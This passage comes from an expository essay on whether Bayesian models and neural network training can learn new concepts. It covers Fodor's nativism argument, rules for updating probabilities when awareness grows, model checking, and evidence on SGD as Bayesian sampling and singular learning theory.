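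Supporters consider this close to ideal. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the computable distributions include essentially any conceivable natural environment. But by Putnam's argument, a learner that detects every computable pattern can't be computable itself. The sum above isn't computable because no program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else.

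Levin's version also admits programs that may stop producing output, and a program can list these programs. The probability of a string x is then the chance that a universal machine (one that can run any program), given random bits as input, outputs a string beginning with x. Short programs contribute more because random bits are more likely to produce them. A computer can approach this probability from below by running more programs for longer. However, a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and this ratio can move up or down as the estimates improve, so nobody can tell how close the current value is. A user has to stop somewhere, but Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that if a computable procedure decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is no longer universal.

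The problem of grue also returns, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Lengths on two universal machines differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, so some universal machine makes "grue" shorter than "green". *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that Solomonoff prediction either depends on an arbitrary choice of language or is essentially uncomputable, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour.

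Even if a learner had unlimited computing power, its winning program for predicting a long series of photographs need not contain a separate routine for cats. One program may call such a routine in ten places, while another repeats the same steps in each place and makes exactly the same predictions. The shorter program gets more weight, but the modeller can't tell from the weights which part of it is the concept.

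### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought the idea of learning a concept was confused. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) traces his argument through three versions.

In 1975, Fodor argued that learning a concept, as opposed to getting it from a drug or a bump on the head, consists of forming hypotheses about what it means and testing them against experience. The learner has to state these hypotheses in concepts it already has. If the new concept is a combination of those, the learner could already express it. If it is primitive, meaning that no combination of other concepts amounts to it, the learner would need the concept itself to state the correct hypothesis, so nobody can learn a primitive concept. Similarly, writing a program in Python doesn't let Python express anything it couldn't express before.

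That version is compatible with a small stock of primitive concepts from which people build all the others. In 1981 Fodor argued that the stock is enormous. He reasoned that attempts to define ordinary words in simpler terms had nearly all failed, so most concepts that we express in a single word must be primitive, and hence unlearned. His examples notoriously included "carburetor". He added that he wasn't convinced himself.

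By 2008 Fodor had extended the argument to combinations of concepts. To test whether a category consists of things that are green or triangular, a learner must already be able to think of something as green or triangular. On this view, what psychologists call concept learning only changes the learner's belief about which concept fits. Fodor still allowed that experience helps people acquire concepts. For instance, they might learn a stereotype of a dog, and a brain process would then produce the concept without any reasoning.

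The premise that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses can be disputed. But standard Bayesian models are built to learn this way, so their defenders need a different reply.

### Latent and explicit hypotheses

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, replies that any learner, human or machine, must have a built-in hypothesis space in the same sense that a Bayesian model does. Rule and Piantadosi describe how this applies to neural networks. The architecture fixes which functions the network can compute under any setting of its weights, and training only picks a setting. If selecting from a fixed space isn't concept learning, then a network trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't learn concepts either. This reply means giving up the idea that learning creates concepts in Fodor's sense, but it removes one reason to think that networks can do something here that Bayesian models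 can't.

Perfors also distinguishes a latent hypothesis space, which contains everything the learner could express, from an explicit one, which contains what the learner is currently considering. In Ellis's version of the number game, the latent space is roughly everything the language model could write in English, and the explicit space is the short list of concepts it generates.

The difference can be very large in practice. A learner that draws programs at random from its prior will find a particular 30-bit program about once in a billion draws. Rule and Piantadosi discuss an argument by Deigan that such a learner can't reliably consider a hypothesis until it has drawn and labeled it, because otherwise it might never find the hypothesis again. Drawing and labeling a hypothesis in this way seems to count as acquiring a concept.

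The search moves a hypothesis from the latent space to the explicit one, whether it uses random draws or proposals from a neural network or language model. Bayes's rule doesn't do this, because an exact Bayesian calculation weighs the entire latent space at once, without distinguishing latent from explicit hypotheses. Anyone who claims that a Bayesian model formed a new concept in this sense should therefore be able to describe the search.

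### Learning without testing hypotheses

Another reply is that not all concept learning works by testing hypotheses. Suppose someone who has never seen a sandwich eats one and can think of it only as "the thing I had for lunch". Weiskopf proposed in 2008 that the mind can attach a new symbol directly to what the description picks out. If lunch is pizza the next day, the description applies to pizza, but the symbol still stands for sandwiches. The person can now represent a property that the description didn't capture.

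Margolis and Laurence give a similar account of how a child might acquire the concept of a dog. The child sees an animal with an unfamiliar shape and creates a new mental symbol for it. Children tend to sort things by shape and to assume that animals of one kind share a hidden essence, and these tendencies gradually tie the symbol to dogs. On Fodor's own theory, a concept stands for dogs because dogs reliably bring it to mind, so the child doesn't need to define "dog" first. Margolis and Laurence offered this only as a sketch of a strategy. Rule and Piantadosi find Weiskopf's approach plausible for some families of concepts, such as natural kinds.

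Bayesian models of unlabelled learning appear to do much the same. Anderson's algorithm opens a new category when an animal fits none of the old ones, and the agent built by Smith and colleagues fills an empty slot. But in these models, the new category consists of probabilities for features that the modeller chose, and the hypothesis space already contained every possible setting of those probabilities. The child's symbol gets its meaning from real dogs, so this reply may answer Fodor about children but not about the models.

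Wu's strongest counterexample is a model that Noah Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum published in 2011. Its language includes a predicate that at first means nothing. As the model learns laws that connect this predicate to others, the predicate comes to mean intervening on a cause. Wu accepts that the model genuinely learns a concept's role, even though its language never changes. However, the model's perceptual cues, such as signs that something is an agent, are built in.

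### Possessing a concept by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi hold that the human mind, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that a computer can. If concepts are computations, such a mind can already express all of them, so learning a concept can't mean becoming able to express it in principle. But real minds have limits, and within those limits learning can increase what someone can express. For example, a mind that can combine only five symbols at a time can't express a concept made of six primitives. Once it has named two groups of three primitives, it can express that concept with two symbols.

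Rule and Piantadosi next question Fodor's inference that a concept has no parts because nobody can define it. A text file is made of bits, not smaller text files. Likewise, "dachshund" may consist of simpler computations that we have no words for, even if it can't be defined in terms of other concepts. They acknowledge that this doesn't answer Fodor's 2008 version of the argument, which also applies to concepts with parts.

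To answer it, they redefine what it means to possess a concept. Let T(c) be the total information in concept c, and R(c) the information that a learner must get from its surroundings to pick c out. The degree of possession is

T(c) − R(c)

They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. All the programs below can produce the text, since a user can type it in.

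| What the program offers | Bits the user must supply | Share possessed |
|---|---|---|
| A keyboard only | about 587,000 | almost none |
| A button for each of 4,850 sentences, unlabelled | about 52,400 | 91% |
| A button for each of 19 chapters, unlabelled | about 57 | over 99.9% |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | nearly all |

(For the sentence buttons, the paper gives 36,316 bits and 94 per cent, but that figure uses natural logarithms.)

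In a Bayesian model, picking out a hypothesis with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If evidence raises a program's probability from 2⁻³⁰ to one half, picking it out takes 1 bit instead of 30. By this measure, the update counts as 29 bits of concept learning, although Fodor dismissed such updates as mere changes in belief.

Fodor could accept all these figures and reply that the learner could express the concept from the beginning. Wu concludes that whether the learner already had the concept depends on what "possessing" a concept means. If a learner possesses every concept its language can express, it gains none by learning within that language. It does gain concepts if possessing one means being able to use it. The second meaning seems more useful, because under the first, the program with only a keyboard possesses every book that anyone will ever write.

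The argument is weaker for specific Bayesian models than for people, because many of these models can't express every computation. With four two-valued features, Rational Rules can express all 65,536 ways of dividing the 16 possible objects into members and non-members. But it can't express any rule about a fifth feature, and R(c) is infinite for such a rule.

### Working out what the modeller supplied

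One can check a particular model without settling what it means to possess a concept. The first step is to list the model's primitives, including its features, the operations that combine them, and any limits on the number or shape of categories. If the target concept is on the list, the model didn't learn it. If it isn't, the next step is to try to express it using the primitives. If that is impossible, no amount of data will help, and the modeller has to add something to the model. If it is possible, −log₂ of the target's prior probability measures, in bits, how improbable the target was before any data. When several expressions mean the same thing, their prior probabilities add up, so the value for the shortest expression alone is an upper limit.

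| Model | Target | Can the model express it? | Prior cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | Powers of two | Yes | about 6 bits |
| Number game | A typical interval, such as 16 to 23 | Yes | about 13 bits |
| Number game | Powers of two except 4 and 32 | No | infinite |
| Rational Rules | Feature 1 is 0 | Yes | 8.2 bits |
| Rational Rules | Features 1 and 3 are both 0, or features 2 and 4 are both 0 | Yes | about 24 bits |
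| Rational Rules | A rule about a fifth feature | No | infinite |

The evidence has to offset the target's extra penalty relative to its rivals. In the model of how children learn to count, for example, the penalty for recursive programs is 36 bits, and each correct use of "six" offsets about 3 of those bits.

As "grue" shows, these results depend on the language. It helps to repeat the calculation with another plausible set of primitives, and it is better still to choose the primitives for reasons unrelated to the target. Anyone testing a system should also note what the test itself supplies. Wu describes two systems that infer the same hidden setting from one example and report the same posterior, but only one passes the setting to its classifier. If the experimenter enters the setting by hand, both classify perfectly. Without this help, the system that doesn't pass the setting to its classifier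 is right only half the time.

A language that can express any computation can always express the concept, so the check depends on how many bits the concept takes to write. Suppose a rule for telling cats from dogs takes 100,000 bits to write in terms of pixel values. If the model learns only from labels, each photograph gives even a perfect rule an advantage of at most one bit over tossing a coin, so the rule needs about 100,000 photographs to overtake guessing. If "upright ears" and "slit pupils" are primitives, a 20-bit rule might do, and it could overtake guessing after about 20 photographs. In that case, whoever chose the primitives supplied most of the concept.

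## Changing the model when a concept was missing from it

Suppose a shelter's model gives the next animal a 0.6 probability of being a cat and a 0.4 probability of being a dog, and somebody brings in a fox. No combination of the model's primitives expresses "fox". The probability of "cat or dog" stays at 1 whatever the learner observes, so photographs of the fox can only move probability between "cat" and "dog".

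In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson say that conditioning requires the learner to become certain of a proposition it had already considered, and to keep all probabilities conditional on that proposition the same. Thinking of foxes for the first time isn't conditioning in this sense, because it changes the set of possibilities. Philosophers and economists call this awareness growth. In the philosophy of science it is known as the problem of new theories, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980 and John Earman took up in 1992. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, had no probability for special relativity to update, because none of them had thought of it.

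### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for awareness growth comes from two economists, Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. When a new possibility appears, the old ones give up probability in proportion, so that their ratios stay the same:

P_new(cat) / P_new(dog) = P_old(cat) / P_old(dog)

If a model gives cats a probability of 0.6 and dogs 0.4, and "fox" is then added at 0.2, cats and dogs share the remaining 0.8 in their old ratio of three to two. Cats get 0.48 and dogs get 0.32. The rule is called "reverse" Bayesianism because conditioning on "not a fox" would restore the original probabilities.

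Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose. In their framework, each state assigns a consequence to every available act. Two acts with two possible consequences give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. The axiom they present as new requires a person to rank lotteries over the familiar consequences the same way before and after the discovery. Another requires the person's preference between two acts to stay the same after the discovery if, in each new state, both acts have the same result. If the person also maximises expected utility, the probabilities of the old states keep their ratios.

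The theorem doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either. That seems fair, but the 0.2 still has to come from somewhere else, such as another shelter's records. Once the learner has that number and a likelihood for foxes, conditioning works again. If 5 per cent of cats, 10 per cent of dogs and 90 per cent of foxes have a white tip to their tails, then seeing a white tip raises the probability of "fox" from 0.2 to 0.76.

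Karni and Vierø apply the same rule to possibilities that a person could describe but had ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the water bred mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about bowls of water and about yellow fever, but didn't think that one could lead to the other. Conditioning doesn't help here either, because the hypothesis space contains the possibility but gives it a probability of zero. Karni and Vierø (2016) later modelled people who expect to discover consequences that they can't yet describe. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the original theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

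### Whether the new concept reduces uncertainty

Recognising foxes raises the entropy of the label from 0.97 to 1.50 bits. Under reverse Bayesianism, this entropy can fall only if "fox" gets a probability above about 0.78. So a learner that gains a concept usually becomes less certain what the next animal will be.

Its predictions can still improve. Suppose the shelter actually takes in 48 per cent cats, 32 per cent dogs and 20 per cent foxes, and 23.6 per cent of all the animals have white tips on their tails. The model with two categories forecasts 7 per cent, with an average log loss of 0.99 bits per animal on this feature. The model with three forecasts 23.6 per cent, which lowers the loss to 0.79 bits. The entropy of the forecast rises from 0.37 to 0.79 bits, because the old forecast was both wrong and too confident. Adding the concept therefore increases the model's uncertainty, even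 about tails, while reducing its error.

Adding the category may also reduce the description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the model and the data encoded with it. Here the data take about 0.2 fewer bits per animal, so if describing the new category takes 50 bits, the total falls after about 250 animals. With only one feature, though, the modeller could get the same saving by raising the rate of white tips among dogs. A category for foxes becomes worth adding when several features occur together, so that a white tip also predicts black legs and a narrow snout.

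### When the new possibility is evidence about the old ones

The figures of 0.48 and 0.32 depend on the assumption that foxes have no more to do with dogs than with cats. If the staff had been recording foxes as dogs, the 0.2 for foxes should come entirely out of "dog". That leaves 0.6 for cats and 0.2 for dogs, which doubles the ratio of cats to dogs from 1.5 to 3.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses two stories to show how serious this problem is. In one, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob, so the probability that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that the flat may have another tenant. If all the old ratios must stay the same, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a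 tenant" must remain equally probable, which leaves a probability of zero for the other tenant. The sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally probable and raise the probability that the singer is a tenant.

In the other story, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You therefore give "heads", "tails" and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. You then realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. This gives you no reason to expect tails more often, so here the probability of "lion" should fall while that of "heads" stays the same. The probabilities given below for the new possibilities are only illustrations.

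| Story | Unaffected alternative | Familiar version | New version | Ratio that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | Landlord 0.4 | Bob 0.4 | Other tenant 0.2 | Landlord to Bob |
| Coin toss | Heads 0.5 | Lion 0.4 | Stonehenge 0.1 | Heads to tails |
| Foxes recorded as dogs | Cat 0.6 | Dog 0.2 | Fox 0.2 | Cat to "recorded as dog" |

The singer and coin examples start with the same probabilities and the same logical relations, yet they require different changes. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism could get both right. She thinks they differ in your attitude to possibilities that you hadn't consciously considered. Another tenant would hardly surprise you on a first visit to communal accommodation, but would astonish you in the small flat of two close friends. A list of probabilities for the possibilities you had already considered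 doesn't include this attitude.

Steele and Stefánsson give an example in which the new possibility works like ordinary evidence. You see your partner, who claimed to be working late, go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. Suppose you had given "affair" a probability of 0.8 and "just good friends" 0.2. The party would explain the lie without an affair, so you might now give "affair" 0.3 and "just good friends" 0.7. The ratio of the first probability to the second has fallen from 4 to less than one half, and this does not seem irrational.

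One defence is that awareness growth itself preserves the ratios, and a separate episode of learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens to prompt this second episode. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead has the learner first revise the set of possibilities and then extend its probabilities to the new set. On this account, Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first step before we can state a rule for the second. The shelter example is consistent with this, since the answer there depends on whether "dog" used to include foxes.

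Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, doubts that there is much of a rule for changing probabilities when a learner becomes aware of a new possibility. He applies six arguments for conditioning on new evidence to awareness growth and finds that they support three different norms, ranging from almost complete conservatism to "anything goes". He still thinks that some old probabilities have to change. Suppose a learner finds out that an animal could be a fox, but still gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. The learner should be willing to pay £6 for a bet that returns £10 if the animal is a cat, and £4 for one that returns £10 if it is a dog. Together the bets break even if it is a cat or a dog and lose £10 if it is a fox. This shows that "fox" needs some probability, but not whether that probability should come from "cat", "dog" or both.

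### Splitting a known category

Adding foxes as a further kind of animal is an expansion of the hypothesis space. A refinement instead splits an existing possibility, for example by dividing dogs into small and large. The obvious rule is to keep the old totals, so "dog" stays at 0.4 and might divide into 0.25 for small dogs and 0.15 for large ones. The entropy of the finer label is then 1.35 bits, and the entropy of the choice between cat and dog is still 0.97 bits. Under this rule a refinement can never lower the entropy of the full label, because it can add uncertainty about the new distinction but leaves the uncertainty about the old one unchanged.

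The rule also has counterexamples. In one by Steele and Stefánsson, you know that the local cinema is showing either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. You then realize that the dialogue may be easy or difficult. The owner is simple-minded and probably picked something easy, and you associate easy dialogue with thrillers. Say you start with a probability of 0.5 for a thriller. If you now give easy dialogue a probability of 0.8, and a thriller 0.7 given easy dialogue and 0.3 given difficult dialogue, the probability of a thriller rises to 0.62. You already had most of the premises, but you couldn't connect them until you thought of difficulty.

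In an example from Pettigrew, you know nothing relevant about Jan's politics, so you give "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative" a probability of a third each. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and you give each of the four positions a quarter, as you would have done had you known of them from the start. This raises the probability of "liberal" from a third to a half. Pettigrew finds the change reasonable because, once you discover that your list was incomplete, you may no longer be bound by your old probabilities.

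His argument works best when the old probabilities reflected ignorance. If the 0.6 and 0.4 came from a thousand intake records, learning the names of two kinds of dog is no reason to revise them.

Some Bayesians avoid the question by having no basic rule for changing probabilities. Pettigrew counts Jon Williamson among those who hold that one's probabilities should at every moment have the highest entropy that the total evidence allows. When the language changes, the learner repeats the calculation in the new language. If the evidence fixes only the ratio of cats to dogs at three to two, this method gives 0.40 to cats, 0.26 to dogs and 0.34 to foxes. It keeps the ratio and, unlike reverse Bayesianism, supplies a probability for the new category. But the 0.34 results only from adding "fox" to the list. With no evidence, cats and dogs would get a half each, and splitting dogs into two kinds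 would raise their share to two thirds. As with "grue", the probabilities depend on the choice of language where one would expect them to depend on evidence.

### Leaving room for "none of the above"

A modeller who expects surprises could reserve some probability for them. Abner Shimony proposed this in 1970, using the name "catch-all" for the hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has listed. Suppose "cat" starts at 0.48, "dog" at 0.32 and "something else" at 0.2. When the learner thinks of foxes, it takes their probability out of "something else", so the expansion becomes a refinement of an existing hypothesis and the total stays at 1.

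The difficulty begins when data come in. Norton, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, uses Bayes's theorem in the form

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

To update the probability of a hypothesis H with Bayes' theorem, one needs the probability of the evidence if H is false, but H could be false in ways nobody has thought of. If the probability of a white-tipped tail given "something else" is 0.01, seeing one lowers the probability of "something else" from 0.2 to 0.03. If it is 0.9, seeing one raises the probability to 0.76. The description "something else" gives no reason to prefer either number. The category "neither" in the model of snout lengths had a likelihood only because the modeller assumed that other animals' scores were spread evenly.

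The odds between the named hypotheses can still be calculated, because they don't depend on the catch-all's likelihood. After a white tip is observed, the odds of cat to dog are three to four. Shimony and the philosopher Wesley Salmon therefore advised restricting the calculation to the hypotheses under investigation. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn suggested giving the catch-all an indefinite probability or no probability at all.

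de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks that all this concedes too much. In standard Bayesian theory, the full space represents what is necessarily true, and that doesn't grow when somebody has an idea. Every case of awareness growth must then be a refinement, and what looks like an expansion is a refinement of the catch-all. In her thesis, de Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, adds that a learner ought not to be certain about anything it hasn't observed. A model that gives "cat or dog" a probability of 1 before the animal arrives is therefore at fault already, quite apart from any later discovery. She also denies that a credence in the catch-all is uniquely hard to justify.

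She may well be right that a careful learner should leave room for the unknown, but the modeller still has to choose a likelihood for the data under the catch-all, and that number determines whether the data count for or against a missing category. The catch-all also contains no description of a fox, so at best it can prompt the modeller to look for one.

### Checking a model without naming an alternative

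Statisticians can detect that a model is missing something without giving the missing hypothesis a likelihood. In a posterior predictive check, they fit the model, simulate data from it, and see whether the real data look unusual by comparison.

Suppose that the modeller has thought only of cats and dogs, and assigns equal prior probability to dogs making up 40 or 80 per cent of the intake. The expected rate of white tips is 7 per cent if the share of dogs is 40 per cent, and 9 per cent if it is 80 per cent. Five of the first 20 animals have white tips.

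1. Update on the data. The probability that 80 per cent are dogs rises from 0.5 to 0.72, since dogs have white tips more often than cats do.
2. Draw one of the two shares at random according to this posterior, generate 20 imaginary animals, and count the white tips. Repeat this many times.
3. Find how often the imaginary count is at least five. This happens in 1.1 per cent of the sets with 40 per cent dogs and 2.9 per cent of those with 80 per cent. Weighted by the posterior, the answer is 2.4 per cent.

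The low figure suggests that the model is wrong about tails. The check is slightly too lenient, because the model was fitted partly to the same five tails. Without the first step, the figure would have been 2.0 per cent. The result also depends on what the modeller chooses to count, and a check on ears might have shown nothing unusual.

The check also doesn't show what is missing. Foxes would explain the white tips, but so would an unusual breed of dog or a mistake in the assumed rates. Somebody has to think of these explanations and build them into a new model. Richard Ngo has criticized Bayesianism in general for neglecting this work of constructing models. Anderson's algorithm and AXIOM can add a category automatically, but only one made of features they already have.

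The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that such checks are central to good Bayesian practice but aren't Bayesian updating. On their account, a statistician uses Bayes's theorem to work out what a model implies, then tests those implications much as any scientist tests a theory. Some Bayesians have objected to such tests altogether, on the grounds that data can't refute a model that only expresses someone's beliefs.

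Rejecting the model because of this check is better described as a second method, which Bayesian inference needs whenever the hypothesis space may be incomplete. The check uses a posterior, but the decision to reject the model doesn't follow from a prior or from Bayes's theorem, and the 2.4 per cent isn't the probability that the model is correct. A defender of a purely Bayesian view could reply that the modeller must have had a rival model in mind, or there would have been no reason to count white tips. This is probably often true, but a vague suspicion has no likelihood, so Bayes's theorem can't be used to compare it with the model.

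### When no candidate is true

Bayesian statisticians call a problem M-closed if one of the candidate models is true, and M-open if none of them is true and nobody can write down the true model. Modeling what a network has learned is nearly always an M-open problem.

A modeller cannot tell from the posterior that a concept is missing. Suppose again that 20 per cent of the animals are foxes and 32 per cent are dogs, but the modeller compares only "40 per cent dogs" with "80 per cent dogs" and looks only at tails. The first candidate predicts white tips on 7 per cent of animals and the second on 9 per cent, while the actual figure is 23.6 per cent. Because 9 is closer, the odds after 200 typical animals are about 5,000 to one in favour of "80 per cent dogs", even though it is a much worse estimate of the share of dogs. In general, the posterior tends to settle on the candidate with the least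 bad predictions, even when those predictions are poor.

For this reason, many statisticians compare models in M-open problems by cross-validation, which measures how well each model predicts observations that weren't used to fit it. A related method, stacking, finds the weighted combination of models that best predicts those observations. The weights aren't probabilities that a model is true, so it can make sense for them to stay split between several false models. In the shelter example, however, stacking would give all its weight to "80 per cent dogs". No combination of the two candidates can predict white tips on more than 9 per cent of animals, and the predictions will stay that poor until somebody changes the assumed rates or adds a category.

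## Judging whether training forms concepts by Bayesian inference

Somebody has to add foxes to a Bayesian model that lists only cats and dogs. A neural network, however, may learn to make distinctions that no one described to it. Its architecture fixes which functions it can compute, so training can count as Bayesian inference if it selects among those functions roughly according to Bayes's theorem.

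### From weights to functions

A prior over weights, like the one a Bayesian neural network starts with, also gives a prior over functions. A function's probability is the probability that randomly chosen weights compute it. Many settings of the weights may compute the same function, so some functions can be far more probable than others even if the modeller treats all weights alike.

Suppose a network has one weight, a threshold, and answers "dog" when an animal's snout score is above that threshold. Before training, every threshold from 0 to 10 is equally probable. The training set contains a cat with a score of 2 and a dog with a score of 8. Only thresholds between 2 and 8 label both correctly, so the posterior is uniform over that range. Two new animals have scores of 3 and 7.

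Now suppose training starts from a random threshold and moves it only as far as needed to label every training animal correctly. A threshold that starts at 1 stops just above 2, and one that starts at 9 stops just below 8.

| Labels for the new animals | Final threshold | Posterior probability | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dog" | 2 to 3 | 0.17 | 0.3 |
| "Cat" at 3, "dog" at 7 | 3 to 7 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
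| Both "cat" | 7 to 8 | 0.17 | 0.3 |

Training and Bayesian inference both give the highest probability to the same function here, because more thresholds compute that function than any other. They give it different probabilities because training stops as soon as no errors remain.

### Comparing a million training runs with a posterior

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for real networks. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small random batch of examples.

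In their main test, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to sort handwritten digits into odd and even. They treated two trained networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. About 10³⁰ such functions are compatible with the 10,000 training images. They ran the training a million times from random starting weights, stopped each run once the network made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. To estimate the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which matches a Bayesian neural network exactly only if the network's layers are infinitely wide.

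The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both training and Bayesian sampling. The two probabilities of each of these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations between the two probabilities with other training methods, and on clothing pictures, film reviews and ionosphere data. They conclude that the preference for functions that generalise well comes mainly from the untrained network, in which far more settings of the weights produce some functions than others.

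The agreement was much weaker when they randomised 20 per cent of the training labels. The functions found by both methods then made up 99.3 per cent of the posterior samples but only 24.3 per cent of the training runs, and the trained networks made more than twice as many test errors as the posterior samples. They attribute this to the posterior no longer favouring a few functions strongly enough to outweigh the other influences on training. Training details also matter with clean labels. When they increased the number of digits per batch from 32 to 512 and trained with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the average error rose from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size, so it can't explain this change.

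The test sets had to be small because doubling their size roughly squares the number of samples needed. Functions that agree on 100 digits may still differ on unusual ones. An error of a factor of ten is also large for some purposes, since it could turn a probability of 0.5 into 0.05.

With clean labels, this result meets the first of the three standards, which requires predicting behaviour on new data with a prior fixed in advance. It doesn't meet the second, which requires finding the model's quantities inside the system. The probabilities describe a million training runs, and each run ends with one network that computes one function. That network need not represent the alternatives or their probabilities. The same is true of each run of Sanborn and colleagues' single-particle filter.

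### Changing the network's prior

A correlation between two sets of probabilities is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the prior. In 2025, Mingard, Rees and colleagues reported such an experiment in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their networks learned functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. After training on 64 combinations, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions still fit the data, and a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the other 64.

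The researchers measured a function's complexity by how much a compression method could shorten the list of its 128 outputs. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In one type of network, the prior probability of each function roughly halved with each extra bit, so every level of complexity had about the same total probability. In the other type, the starting weights were eight times as spread out. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that together they had nearly all the probability. After SGD training, the first type generalised much better than the second when the correct function was simple.

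The researchers also predicted how complex the learned functions would be. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by (1 − ε)ᵐ, where m is the number of training examples and ε is the share of all inputs that the best functions at that level get wrong. For example, a function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has a probability of 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1 per cent, of fitting 64 random examples. These predictions matched the main trends across 1,000 training runs for each kind of target and each size of training set.

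This meets the first standard more convincingly, because the researchers changed the prior and the trained networks' behaviour changed as predicted. It also partly meets the third standard, explaining how a concept arose, because it shows why training ends at a simple function when many complex ones fit equally well. However, Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that SGD probably also enables feature learning, which the untrained network's prior doesn't explain. A quantity that comes to track upright ears is one such learned feature. Their results are therefore better evidence about where a network puts a boundary than about how it learns new features for drawing one.

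### Gradient descent as a sampler of weights

Other researchers have looked for a posterior in how the weights move during training. With a constant step size, SGD approaches a minimum of the loss and then bounces around it, because each batch of examples differs slightly. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that the weights it visits can approximate a posterior with suitable training settings. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like a standard method for sampling the posterior if its noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions.

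Ordinary SGD doesn't meet that condition, but an engineer can add suitable noise. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives that, for a two-layer network trained with this noise, the long-run distribution of the weights is a posterior whose prior and assumed measurement error depend on the training settings. So gradient-based training can be Bayesian sampling, but how far ordinary training departs from it is an open question.

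In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) compare late training to diffusion through a porous material, where a particle reaches some regions easily and others hardly ever. They derive a tempered version of the posterior, in which each probability is raised to a power and the results are rescaled to sum to one. For example, a power of one half turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.67 and 0.33. They tested this on small networks trained on an artificial data set. SGD ended up in one group of solutions more often than an approximate posterior predicted, but tempering that posterior removed almost all of the difference.

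This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers chose the scale that determines the power by checking how well the results fit. The first standard would require them to fix that scale in advance and test it on other networks. They also assume that training approximately settles, and acknowledge that the theory doesn't explicitly cover methods such as Adam.

### Free energy and sudden distinctions

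Networks sometimes improve in jumps, with long periods of little change in between. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, explains how a posterior can do the same. Its central quantity is the free energy, which here means minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data when averaged over its prior. (In active inference, "free energy" means an upper bound on this quantity.) For the weights around a particular solution, it is approximately

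F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of examples, L is the solution's average loss per example, and the logarithm is natural. The local learning coefficient λ measures how complex the solution effectively is. The lower the free energy, the more posterior probability the solution has.

λ measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings near a solution shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. If good settings are those with a loss within a small amount ε of the minimum, their volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller. Suppose the extra loss is a² + b², where a and b are the errors in two weights. The good settings then form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the second weight doesn't affect the loss, the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. In simple cases like these, each weight that needs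 an exact value adds 1/2 to λ.

The second term of the formula follows from this volume. With n examples, most of the posterior probability near a solution lies where the extra loss is below roughly 1/n. The share of weights in that region is proportional to n^−λ, so its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant.

Suppose a coarse solution treats all small animals as cats, with L = 0.10 and λ = 2, and a finer one also recognises small dogs, with L = 0.09 and λ = 10. The difference between their free energies gives the log odds.

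| Examples | Coarse solution | Finer solution | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 | more than 10¹⁹ to 1 for coarse |
| 6,000 | 617.4 | 627.0 | about 15,000 to 1 for coarse |
| 7,100 | 727.7 | 727.7 | about even |
| 8,000 | 818.0 | 809.9 | about 3,300 to 1 for finer |

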